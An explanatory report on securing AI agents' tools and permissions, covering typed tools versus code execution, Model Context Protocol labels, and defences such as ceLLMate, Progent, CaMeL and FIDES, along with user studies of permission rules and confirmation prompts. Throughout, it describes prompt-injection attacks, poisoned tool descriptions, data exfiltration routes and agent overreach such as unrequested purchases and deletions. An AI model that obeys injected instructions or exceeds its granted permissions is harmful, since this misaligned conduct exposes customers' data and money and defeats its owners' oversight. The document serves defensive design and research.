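Independent tests have mostly had similar results. Patel and colleagues gave 14 models the same 309 requests, once with ordinary tool calls and once with code, and 11 of the models did at least as well with code. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with code because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their scripts crashed. Code helped most when a task needed a long series of calls, and was 18.8 points more accurate when there were 12 or more in a row.

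The same study found that Claude Sonnet 5 stopped issuing tool calls altogether when the number of separate calls requested in one step reached some point above 70, but it could write a script that made 100. Such a script would help a shop that has to refund 100 buyers of a recalled lamp, though it would also repeat any mistake 100 times. The test tools returned the arguments they received without contacting a real service, so the study measured whether a model makes the right calls, not how well it handles the results.

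*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three models on 119 tasks with 42 tools, using simulated services that returned data. Code mode used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary tool calls. With code mode, success rose from 86% to 99% for one model and from 36% to 55% for another. The third model's improvement was too small to rule out chance.

These gains depended on good documentation. When Rai removed the notes describing what each tool returned, the weakest model succeeded only 16% of the time, worse than with ordinary tool calls. A model writes its script before the data arrives, so it needs a description of the data's format. Rai wrote the notes by hand, which a developer with hundreds of tools may not have time to do.

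Long lists of typed tools also have drawbacks. The agent's software normally loads every definition into the model's context before the task begins. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools from five common services, and it has seen definitions take up 134,000. In its most striking example, presenting the tools as code files that the agent opened only as needed cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Similar tool names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, also cause mistakes.

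But a developer can shorten the list without giving up typed tools. Anthropic's tool search gives the model a search function and loads only the three to five definitions it needs. In an example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. In internal tests with large collections of tools, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 88.1%. The problems with long lists are therefore a poor reason to replace a refund tool with a shell.

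### Tool lists that change and labels that mislead

The tools available to an agent can change while it is working. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software asks a server, which is a program that provides tools, for a list of them. The software may cache this list, or keep a copy, for as long as the server permits, according to a blog post the project published before the July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It can also subscribe to notices that the list has changed and then fetch the new one. For example, if a payment provider added a tool for cancelling subscriptions, an agent halfway through a shop's refunds could start using it.

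The version of 28 July 2026 made these changes more predictable. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), the protocol no longer has its own sessions, and the tool list no longer varies between connections. The list may still change over time or with the caller's authorisation, but under the specification a server must not change it as a side effect of earlier requests on the connection. A server therefore cannot offer something like a cockpit menu, in which calling one tool reveals others.

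The new version also moves some of the state into the arguments. A server that keeps a shopping basket can no longer use the connection to determine which basket the agent means. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, the server should return an identifier for each new basket and require it in later calls. A checker can then tell which basket a call will affect, although it still has to look up the contents.

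A tool can also change while keeping its name. Suppose that a week after the owner approves `refund_payment`, the provider adds an option that cancels the whole order. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats such schema changes, new connections and new permissions as safety matters in their own right. The shop's software could store a fingerprint of the approved definition and ask the owner for approval again when the definition changes. This would catch the new option but would miss a change to the provider's code that leaves the definition the same.

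The protocol lets developers label a tool with four yes-or-no hints: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a developer omits the labels, the agent's software is supposed to treat the tool as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and interacts with the outside world. Programs differ in how strictly they follow these defaults.

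Software can use a label to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt only if the label comes from a trusted source. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol, asked how a program could use a label it cannot trust. The project left each program to determine whether the source is trustworthy.

Labels can also mislead when developers apply them honestly. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and an email to 2,000 customers is additive. A careful developer could therefore mark the shop's mailing tool as non-destructive, even though nobody can take the email back. A refund is additive in the same sense. An owner who wants prompts for irreversible actions can't rely on the destructive label to identify them.

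A label on one tool also cannot describe the danger of combining it with others. A tool that searches emails is fairly harmless alone, but it becomes much riskier if the agent can also read text from strangers and send messages out, because an injected instruction could then cause the agent to find private data and send it to someone else. The project is considering further labels to help software recognise such combinations.

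Tool search saves tokens, but it also gives whoever writes the tool descriptions more influence over what the agent does. In Rai's tests, when a language model narrowed the list of tools, a poisoned description could completely control which ones the model selected.

### Attaching meaning to a click

Typed tools are not always available. The lamp shop's supplier, for instance, may offer only a website, so the agent has to order by clicking through the site's pages. Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a Chrome extension, to check what an agent does in such cases. It examines the HTTP request, the structured message that the browser sends to the website after a click, rather than the click itself.

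The meaning of a request varies much less than that of a click. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, one kind of request adds an SSH key, which gives its holder access to the user's code. That request has the same effect whichever button the agent presses to trigger it. A browser also has to send a request to change nearly anything on a website, so a rule applied to requests is hard to get around.

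The system needs a list that matches requests to named actions, such as viewing a cart or placing an order. Meng and colleagues call this an agent sitemap and expect each website's developers to publish one. The developers, or another trusted party, also write policies that allow an action, forbid it, or allow it only if a condition is met.

When the user describes a task, a language model selects the fewest policies the task needs and fills in any limits, such as a maximum purchase of $50. The user confirms the selection, and the extension then checks every request against those policies. The model reads the user's task and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so an instruction hidden in a page cannot widen the agent's permissions.

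Spending limits were awkward to enforce. The request that places an Amazon order does not include the total, so the extension has to copy it from the page, the only place it appears. If the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page updates, the extension may approve the order based on the old total. To prevent this, the researchers slowed the agent down between actions. A limit of $50 per order would also let the agent place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can count orders too.

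To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that stood in for an agent under an attacker's complete control. Each attempted a harmful action on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's SSH key, while the user's task required only reading and writing comments on reported problems. ceLLMate blocked all 12. In a separate test, it increased the average page-loading time from 13.9 seconds to between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds (7% to 15%), depending on the length of the sitemap.

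The perfect score is limited evidence of security, since every script needed an action that the policies forbade. An attacker who could reach the same goal through a permitted action would succeed. For example, ceLLMate can let an agent post comments but does not check their contents, so the agent could post private data in one.

Choosing the policies is less reliable than enforcing them. Three leading models of late 2025 selected the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks on each type of website. When a shopping task also called for specific values, such as a spending limit, they got the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of 32 cases. The user might not notice a wrong value in the confirmation window.

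The largest obstacle is probably adoption. The researchers wrote a sitemap for 51 GitLab functions by hand, and every other site would need its own and have to keep it current. Where an entry is missing or wrong, the user again relies on the model's judgment. Websites could solve the problem more directly by offering typed tools for purchases and other important actions. Meng and colleagues doubt this will happen soon, noting that most websites took about two decades to adopt TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic.

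### General tools for drafts, narrow tools for payments

The lamp shop can use both kinds of tool. Its agent could use a code interpreter and a searchable copy of the order database for work that is easy to redo, such as analysing complaints or drafting the newsletter. Refunds, mailings and deletions would each have a narrow typed tool. The deletion tool might accept only a cut-off date and reject any date within the past seven years, so the agent could not delete recent orders however it interpreted the request.

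This design works only if the agent has no other way to produce the same effect. The shop can ensure this by limiting which passwords and access keys the agent can use. It would keep the payment provider's key on the server that runs `refund_payment`, where the agent's shell cannot read it, so a script that contacted the provider directly could not move money. The owner would also have to give the agent a read-only database account, to stop it adding rows to the table of pending refunds, and keep the agent's browser logged out of the provider's website. Leaving any of these routes open would defeat the cap, just as the shell defeated Zup's block on deleting files.

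*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* recommends using credentials that each cover one tool and expire, and refusing by default anything the owner has not allowed. Someone who steals such a credential can use only that tool, and only until the credential expires.

The code interpreter can still call some of the typed tools. Anthropic lets developers choose which tools a script may call, and suggests choosing those that are safe to repeat or run in parallel. By that standard, scripts should not be able to call a refund tool, since running it twice may pay the customer twice. If the owner allows it anyway, the developer's software still receives a separate request for each refund and can check each one. But a loop could issue 300 refunds of $40 that each pass the check, or $12,000 in all, so the shop needs a daily limit as well as a per-order limit.

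Narrow tools again leave the agent unable to handle some unforeseen tasks, but only for the actions where mistakes do the most harm. For example, if the refund tool cannot handle a customer who paid twice from two accounts, the agent has to pass the case to the owner. That is acceptable a few times a year, but a case that comes up every week probably justifies a new tool. Adding an argument to the refund tool that accepts any database command would be a mistake. The tool would become as hard to check as the general query, while its name would still suggest that it was safe.

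Agents can also write tools for themselves. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), phone agents with self-made tools scored about 4.5 percentage points higher on average than agents that only used the screen, and needed 6.5 interactions per task instead of 8.1. Such a tool may have a clear name and typed arguments, but no person has reviewed its code. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* would prohibit tools that a model creates on the fly and require human approval for any new one. That seems right for payments, but too strict for drafts and searches if the new tool runs in a sandbox and holds no important credentials.

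### Are narrow tools measurably safer?

The argument for narrow tools is strong, but there is little direct evidence of how much harm they prevent. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares typed tools with a command line on 14 points, and rates typed tools better on security and governance and the command line better on setup, speed and cost. These ratings are judgments about the two designs, not counts of harmful actions. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* tested code mode and, according to Rai's summary, found that it saved time and tokens but increased the attack surface. A larger attack surface gives attackers more ways in but does not necessarily lead to more damage.

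Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to a measurement in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They asked models to carry out 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, through either a terminal or a graphical interface. GPT-5 completed 42% of the tasks through the terminal and 21% through the graphical interface. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, completed 65% and 17%, respectively.

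Both interfaces are general, so the comparison is not direct evidence about a typed refund tool. Much of the gap also arose because agents that worked by screen opened the wrong programs and got stuck in them. The protection these mistakes provide disappears as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 44 percentage points more of the malicious tasks by screen than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tasks also involved deliberate misuse, whereas the shop owner is more worried about errors, overreach and prompt injection.

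*ShellBench* (2026) measures safety on everyday tasks, such as whether an agent withholds private information when replying to emails, but it compares models and the software around them rather than types of tool. *MCPWorld* left the trade-off between a general shell and safer specialised tools to future research. Researchers have since begun to compare typed tools with command lines under controlled conditions, as in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026).

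To answer the owner's question, researchers could give two groups of agents the same model, refunds to process and malicious emails to read. One group would have a shell with the payment key, and the other would have only the capped refund tool. The researchers would measure how much money each group sent to the wrong people and how many legitimate refunds it failed to make.

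## Permission rules and how they are enforced

Even with a narrow refund tool, somebody has to decide which refunds to allow. Permission rules let the shop owner make many of these decisions in advance.

### How a rule engine decides

A rule engine is the software that applies the rules. It compares each call with the conditions of every rule and returns one of three decisions: allow, ask or deny. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built one for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. If several rules match a call, the most restrictive decision wins. If no rule matches, the engine asks the user. Counting allow as 0, ask as 1 and deny as 2, the procedure fits on one line:

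decision = the highest value among the matching rules, or 1 if no rule matches

Suppose the shop owner writes four rules.

| Rule | Decision | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | `refund_payment` | The amount is $50 or less |
| 2 | Ask | `refund_payment` | The customer has had another refund in the past 30 days |
| 3 | Allow | `send_email` | The message has one recipient |
| 4 | Deny | `delete_orders` | The cut-off date falls within the past seven years |

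The agent now makes three calls. It first tries to refund $40 to a customer who also got money back last week. Rules 1 and 2 both match, and "ask" is stricter than "allow", so the owner gets a prompt. It then tries to email 2,000 customers in one message. Rule 3 covers only messages with one recipient, so no rule matches and the owner gets another prompt. Finally, it tries to delete every order placed before January 2024. Rule 4 blocks the call without prompting the owner.

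Under this scheme, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and adding an "ask" or "deny" rule can never give the agent more freedom than a matching "allow" rule would. But exceptions are awkward to write. If the owner denies all emails and then adds a rule allowing emails to the accountant, the "deny" rule still blocks emails to the accountant. The owner has to put the exception in the condition of the "deny" rule.

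The engine has to look up the customer's earlier refunds to apply rule 2. If the lookup fails, the engine should ask rather than assume there were none.

### Scope, expiry and revocation

The scope of a permission is the set of resources, amounts, recipients and times it covers. Rule 1 limits only the size of each refund, so it needs a daily limit too, as does the refund tool's own cap. Rule 3 has a worse gap, because the engine stops one message to 2,000 people but would allow 2,000 separate messages, each to one person. A daily limit on the number of messages would close this gap.

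Permissions also need an end date. Without one, if the owner raises the refund limit to $200 for two weeks during a recall, the higher limit stays until somebody remembers to lower it. Wang and colleagues call the general problem scope creep, in which each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do and nothing narrows it again. Of the 21 products they examined, only two, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, supported any narrowing.

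Researchers have paid little attention to revocation too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that give users a say in an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Another two systems learned from users' choices but gave users no way to prevent or undo this learning. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents handled revocation better, though they could find no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke a folder permission from an old session.

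A revoke button can also mislead users when permissions overlap. In *AC4A* (2026), a system that lets users grant access in ordinary language, removing one permission may leave the same access in place because another permission covers it, so users have to keep track of overlaps. In the shop, the owner might cancel the agent's permission to email one supplier and forget that another rule lets it email everyone in the address book.

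Showing the access that remains after each change would help more than showing a list of rules. *AC4A* already does something similar when it refuses a request. Its dashboard shows which part of the requested access no permission covers yet, so the user knows what to add.

### Rules written for each task

The shop's four rules stay the same for every task, but answering complaints requires different permissions from preparing a newsletter. Few owners would write new rules for each task, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them.

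A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a particular recipient. The software checks "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it normally returns an error that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task, so the agent can try another approach. Developers can have it stop the agent or notify the user instead.

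Blocking calls that match no rule is safer than allowing them, because a forgotten permission holds up some work, while a forgotten prohibition can cause harm. This matters when a model writes the rules, since it may leave some out. Wang and colleagues report that the rules a model generated for a system called AgentSpec captured only 71% of the necessary constraints.

In Progent, the model writes the first set of rules before the agent begins. As in ceLLMate, it reads only trusted text at this stage, in this case the user's request and the list of tools. But some limits become clear only during the work. If the owner asks for a refund for the customer who complained about a brass lamp, the agent has to find the complaint before anyone can restrict the refund tool to order 1182. The agent may also need a tool that the first rules left out.

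Progent therefore lets a model revise the rules after a tool returns its result. First, a model decides whether the call was of a kind that might justify a change, without seeing the result. If so, a model reads the result and proposes new rules. An attacker may have written part of that result, so the software compares the two sets of rules before accepting the change. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the new ones allow, the change takes effect automatically only if:

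A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules must not allow any call that the old ones blocked. Restricting refunds to order 1182 passes this test. Adding permission to email the customer list fails it and so requires approval, even if the model found the email that suggested the change convincing. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the two sets of rules. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can shrink but never grow between approvals.

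With GPT-4o as the model, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

These results reflect the model's rule-writing more than the solver. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which removes the solver's protection. The first set of rules alone cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider, but a busy shop owner may not review them as carefully as someone in a security test.

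Like a capped refund tool, Progent can't prevent harm done through permitted calls alone. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to pick the attacker's product from several acceptable ones.

Progent also lets several people set rules, in layers of priority. The owner's rules might rank above an employee's. A lower layer decides only the calls that the higher layers have neither allowed nor forbidden, so the employee can't undo the owner's ban or forbid something the owner has explicitly allowed. Under Yan's scheme, the employee's ban would apply in the second case because the stricter rule wins.

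### Keeping outsiders' text away from the planner

In Progent, the model that plans the work still reads emails and web pages that an attacker may have written. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading such content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how CaMeL works.

A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs a fact from an email, a second model reads the email and extracts the fact. This second model is quarantined, meaning that it can't call tools and that the interpreter stores its answers without showing them to the planning model.

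Suppose the owner asks the agent to email the customer on order 1182 the delivery date from the courier's latest message. The plan has four steps: fetch the message, extract the date, look up the customer's address and send the email. If the courier's message also contains an instruction to forward the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it cannot add a fifth step.

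An attacker could still tamper with the data that passes through the plan. If the plan took the customer's address from the courier's message, the attacker could supply a different address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, it checks the tool, the arguments and these records against a policy, and allows or denies the call. A policy could, for instance, prevent order details from being sent to an address that came from an outside message. A false delivery date would probably get through, since the plan is supposed to take the date from the courier.

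*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers the design suitable for companies that can't retrain the models they use, but criticises the choice of Python. Python lets variables change type, errors redirect a program and programs inspect themselves, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps. It is less suited to a request like "Read this complaint and do whatever seems fair", because the right steps depend on what the complaint says. Michael and Roesner write that designs of this kind are hard to keep flexible while the agent is working. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes and requires changes to the agent's internal structure.

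*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tests a stricter design than CaMeL, in which the planner can pass tool results along but can't read them or have another model read them. The researchers counted no successful attacks against it on AgentDojo. But it completed only 38% to 57% of the tasks, depending on which of the benchmark's four settings was used, compared with 70% to 99% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL should have a smaller drop in task completion, since it can have its second model read tool results.

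### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed this planner as a step towards a more flexible system called FIDES. It attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label records who could have written it, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets labels as follows:

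writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, suppose the owner and the bookkeeper may read the shop's accounts, and the owner and the sales assistant may read the complaints. Only the owner may then read a report that draws on both. Anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the report, so a single complaint from a stranger makes the whole report untrusted.

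Software then checks each call against policies about the labels. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Neither policy depends on detecting an attack. If a stranger's email has influenced a decision to forward the customer list, the first policy blocks the call regardless of the email's wording.

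The first policy would severely limit an ordinary agent. Once the agent had read one complaint, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, so it could no longer issue refunds. FIDES avoids much of this problem by hiding untrusted data from the planning model. The model can still use trusted data, such as the date of an email, and refer to the hidden text by a variable name. It can also have a quarantined model process the hidden text.

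Sometimes the planner has to know what the hidden text says to choose the next step. FIDES can then have the quarantined model answer only yes or no to a question such as "Does this customer want a refund?" The label on the answer records that it contains one bit of information, and a policy can allow consequential actions based on such answers. An attacker might still turn a "no" into a "yes", but can't fit a new instruction into one bit. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of AgentDojo's tasks didn't need it.

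With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none succeeded once the software enforced the policies. Costa and colleagues reached these figures after removing cases that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. They got a perfect score partly because they labelled a type of data untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Someone deploying a real agent has to guess which data attackers will use.

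The policies were expensive. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | No protection | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary agent with policies 42%, and FIDES with the same policies 50%. Anyone deciding whether to install FIDES would care more about the 34-point loss against the unprotected agent than the eight-point gain over the ordinary one, which Costa and colleagues emphasise. A stronger model reduces the loss. In the travel setting, OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of tasks with FIDES, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

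Better models can't remove all of the loss, because the policies are meant to block many of the tasks that failed. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior that prompt injection attacks rely on. In the shop, FIDES would stop the agent from paying a supplier based only on instructions in an invoice. The owner would probably want that for a new supplier but find it tiresome for one that sends the same bill every month.

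*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a planner that builds on FIDES. FIDES checks a call only after the planner has chosen it, whereas PRUDENTIA takes the policies into account when choosing its steps. A planner that knows the policies could, for example, send the delivery update before opening any complaints, to avoid having to ask the owner afterwards. On the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks, PRUDENTIA completed more tasks and relied less on human approval than earlier systems that enforced the same policies. It still asks users to override its default policies, which Michael and Roesner consider a heavy burden.

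Attacks succeeded slightly more often against Progent than against FIDES, but Progent's agent lost far fewer tasks. The two studies counted attacks differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. For refunds with a $50 limit, the shop could accept an occasional successful attack in return for an agent that completes more of its tasks. But a single attack that sends out the customer list would expose everyone on it, so a strict rule about where that data may go seems worth losing some tasks.

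### What researchers propose and what products offer

Michael and Roesner compared their 21 systems on three aims. Twelve systems demanded little effort from users, 11 had rules with a formal basis (which software can reason about exactly) and 12 had deterministic enforcement (which doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment), but none achieved all three.

These aims are hard to achieve together. Formal rules require more precision than most users have the time or training to provide. Systems that spare users this work often use a model to guess or interpret what the user wants, and the model can be wrong. Of the 12 systems that required little user effort, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formally grounded rules.

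Michael and Roesner thought *AC4A* and PRUDENTIA came closest to meeting all three aims, but *AC4A* doesn't fully define the formal basis of its rules, and PRUDENTIA requires too much of users. They assessed the August 2025 version of Progent and classed it as a system in which users write structured rules. With a model drafting the rules and a solver checking every change, Progent arguably comes as close as the other two, although nothing proves that the model's first draft matches what the user wanted.

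They also found that no system had a mathematical proof that its enforcement software worked correctly. Such a proof would be difficult, but the enforcement software is a small part of an agent, so it's a sensible place to start.

Companies have mostly chosen simpler methods. Most of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined let users set boundaries, approve actions or write policies. None let users label data as trusted or untrusted, although eight academic papers had proposed ways to do so. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between labeling and how people think, since an owner can easily say which folder the agent may open but doesn't normally sort emails by who could have influenced their contents.

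Their survey also found no product that used intent anchoring, in which a model checks each action against the user's original request. That finding now looks out of date, or at least dependent on a narrow definition, because Anthropic says Claude Code's automated reviewer checks whether actions match what the user intended.

### When ordinary users write the rules

Rules can protect the shop only if the owner writes rules that determine whether an action is allowed. In August 2026, Yan tested how people without a professional software background would use permission rules. The 113 participants, all living in the United States, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting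 an old timesheet.

One group had to approve or refuse every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically, but none was overreach.

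| | Approval of every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions and for their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all of the necessary actions. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too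 small to rule out chance, partly because setting the rules took time.

Most of the rules left the user to decide on each action as it came up. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. This can be a sensible choice when a category includes both useful and unwanted actions. A ban on spending would have blocked the unwanted lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport that the user had requested. In the private information category, every action was overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything useful. But people couldn't have known this when they set their rules, and 23 of them chose "ask".

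The third group faced 245 overreach actions, seven per person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. So protection was weak far more because of how people answered prompts than because of badly chosen "allow" rules.

The experiment can't show why this group approved so much more. Part of the difference may be that participants who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, so more permissive participants answered a larger share of them. But this can't explain all of it, because the 133 approvals alone amount to 54% of all 245 overreach actions, while the group asked to approve each action let only 40% through. Perhaps people who had set up their own rules felt that these had already dealt with the serious risks, but Yan didn't test this.

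In automated review, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the 53.9% reflects their decisions, not the model's. It is little evidence of how well a model would do if it had the final say.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, either. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but 88% of the people who were asked to approve each action agreed to it. Before the simulation, participants had said which kinds of action they would want the assistant to take. User-written rules and automated review did not differ reliably in how well they matched these preferences. The experiment gives better evidence that people let an agent go beyond its task than that they let it do things they would regret.

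Yan, the study's only author, had no access to an ethics board and so ran it without an ethics review. Yan registered the analysis plan in advance and at first assigned participants at random, but later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone. The pattern was similar among the first 94 eligible participants, all randomly assigned. Those with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved every action, though only 16 of the 94 wrote rules. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk.

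### From "never delete" to a list of tools

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. Yan's rule engine uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to categorize each tool based on its name, description and inputs. The experiment used categories that Yan had checked beforehand, so the model's mistakes didn't affect the results.

Three people labelled 120 tools to provide a standard for comparison. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model identified the main kind of action for 90% of those tools and the complete set of actions for 69%. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, so the model might do better on an ordinary collection.

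Yan then simulated "never" rules for each kind of action. Using the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have left alone. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This safeguard could catch only mistakes the model was unsure about, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the engine's confidence threshold.

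The model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, and the action labels for five of them varied. The model also isn't given a call's arguments, so a general database tool gets the same label whether the agent is reading one row or deleting thousands. Yan didn't test tools with deliberately deceptive descriptions, and concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. A team with a dozen tools could avoid the problem by checking each label by hand.

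### How allow rules become too broad

If "ask" rules produce too many prompts, people can replace them with "allow" rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are narrow, such as permission to run a project's tests. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which runs whatever program it receives. If these are percentages of all users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule let the agent run almost anything.

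The rule `Bash(python:*)` matches every command that begins with "python", so it is less specific than it looks. A programmer who adds it to stop prompts about a harmless script also permits every Python script the agent might write later.

Software that suggests rules can make the same mistake. Janus, a system for comparing permission designs by Brigham and colleagues (2026), includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not suit a later one.

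Yan suggests building narrower rules from repeated decisions. If the owner keeps approving emails to the same supplier, the software could propose a rule for that supplier and continue to ask about new recipients. The proposal should also include an end date and a daily limit, since a rule based on last month's habits may be wrong a few months later.

Claude Code handles the broadest rules differently. When its automated reviewer is on, in what Anthropic calls auto mode, the software ignores any "allow" rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, so those commands go to the reviewer. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. The same rule therefore has a different effect in each mode, which can lead to a mode error. A programmer might switch to manual approval to supervise a risky job more closely, but an old `python:*` rule would then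 let the agent's scripts run without a prompt or a review. Deleting such rules before switching prevents this.

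## Confirmation prompts

An "ask" rule leaves the decision to a person at the moment of action, so how well it protects the shop depends on how well that person answers. In Yan's experiment, people approved two thirds of the overreach that their own "ask" rules sent them for approval. Some prompts give people too little information to judge by, and even good prompts lose their effect when there are too many.

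### The parts of a prompt

The designer of a confirmation prompt has to decide what triggers it, what it shows, what the answer covers and how long the answer lasts. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of a design guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives advice on all four.

A prompt can appear because a rule requires it, no rule matches, or the software detects a risk. In Cloudscape's scheme, prompts for riskier actions take more effort to answer. Routine tool calls get a simple "Allow" button. A single consequential action requires an explicit choice to approve or reject, and some irreversible ones also require typing. Microsoft has argued that software should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

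Cloudscape's prompt shows the tool's name, a short description and, if the tool runs a command, the full command. Other details, such as the arguments, can go in an expandable section. For a refund, that section could hide the amount and the payee until the user opens it.

A confirmation prompt can let the person change an action as well as approve or reject it. Bedrock Agents, an AWS product for building agents, has one kind of prompt for confirming an action and another that returns control to the person, who can change the arguments before the action runs. The shop owner could use the second kind to reduce a $40 refund to $25.

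For routine calls, Cloudscape lets the user choose whether an answer lasts for one call, for the current chat or permanently. The two longer options cover every later call to the same tool. If a user chose "Allow for this chat" on a $40 refund, the agent could refund $4,000 to someone else without asking. Cloudscape leaves this choice out of prompts for single consequential actions, and designers should do the same for every refund large enough to need a prompt.

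When a prompt goes unanswered, Cloudscape recommends cancelling the request after a time and reporting that nothing ran. Silence should never count as approval, since the owner may be away.

### Rewriting the refund prompt

A careless developer might give the shop this prompt:

> Allow `refund_payment`?
>
> The assistant will process the refund the customer asked for.
>
> [Always allow] [Allow] [Cancel]

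The owner can't tell who will get the money or how much, and the first button gives up control of every future refund. A better prompt would look like this:

> Refund $40.00 to Maria Lopez?
>
> To: the Visa card ending 4417 that paid for order 1182 (one brass lamp, $40.00)
>
> Earlier refunds on this order: none
>
> Reason, from the customer's email: the lamp arrived broken
>
> You cannot cancel this refund once it is sent. To get the money back, you would have to ask the customer.
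>
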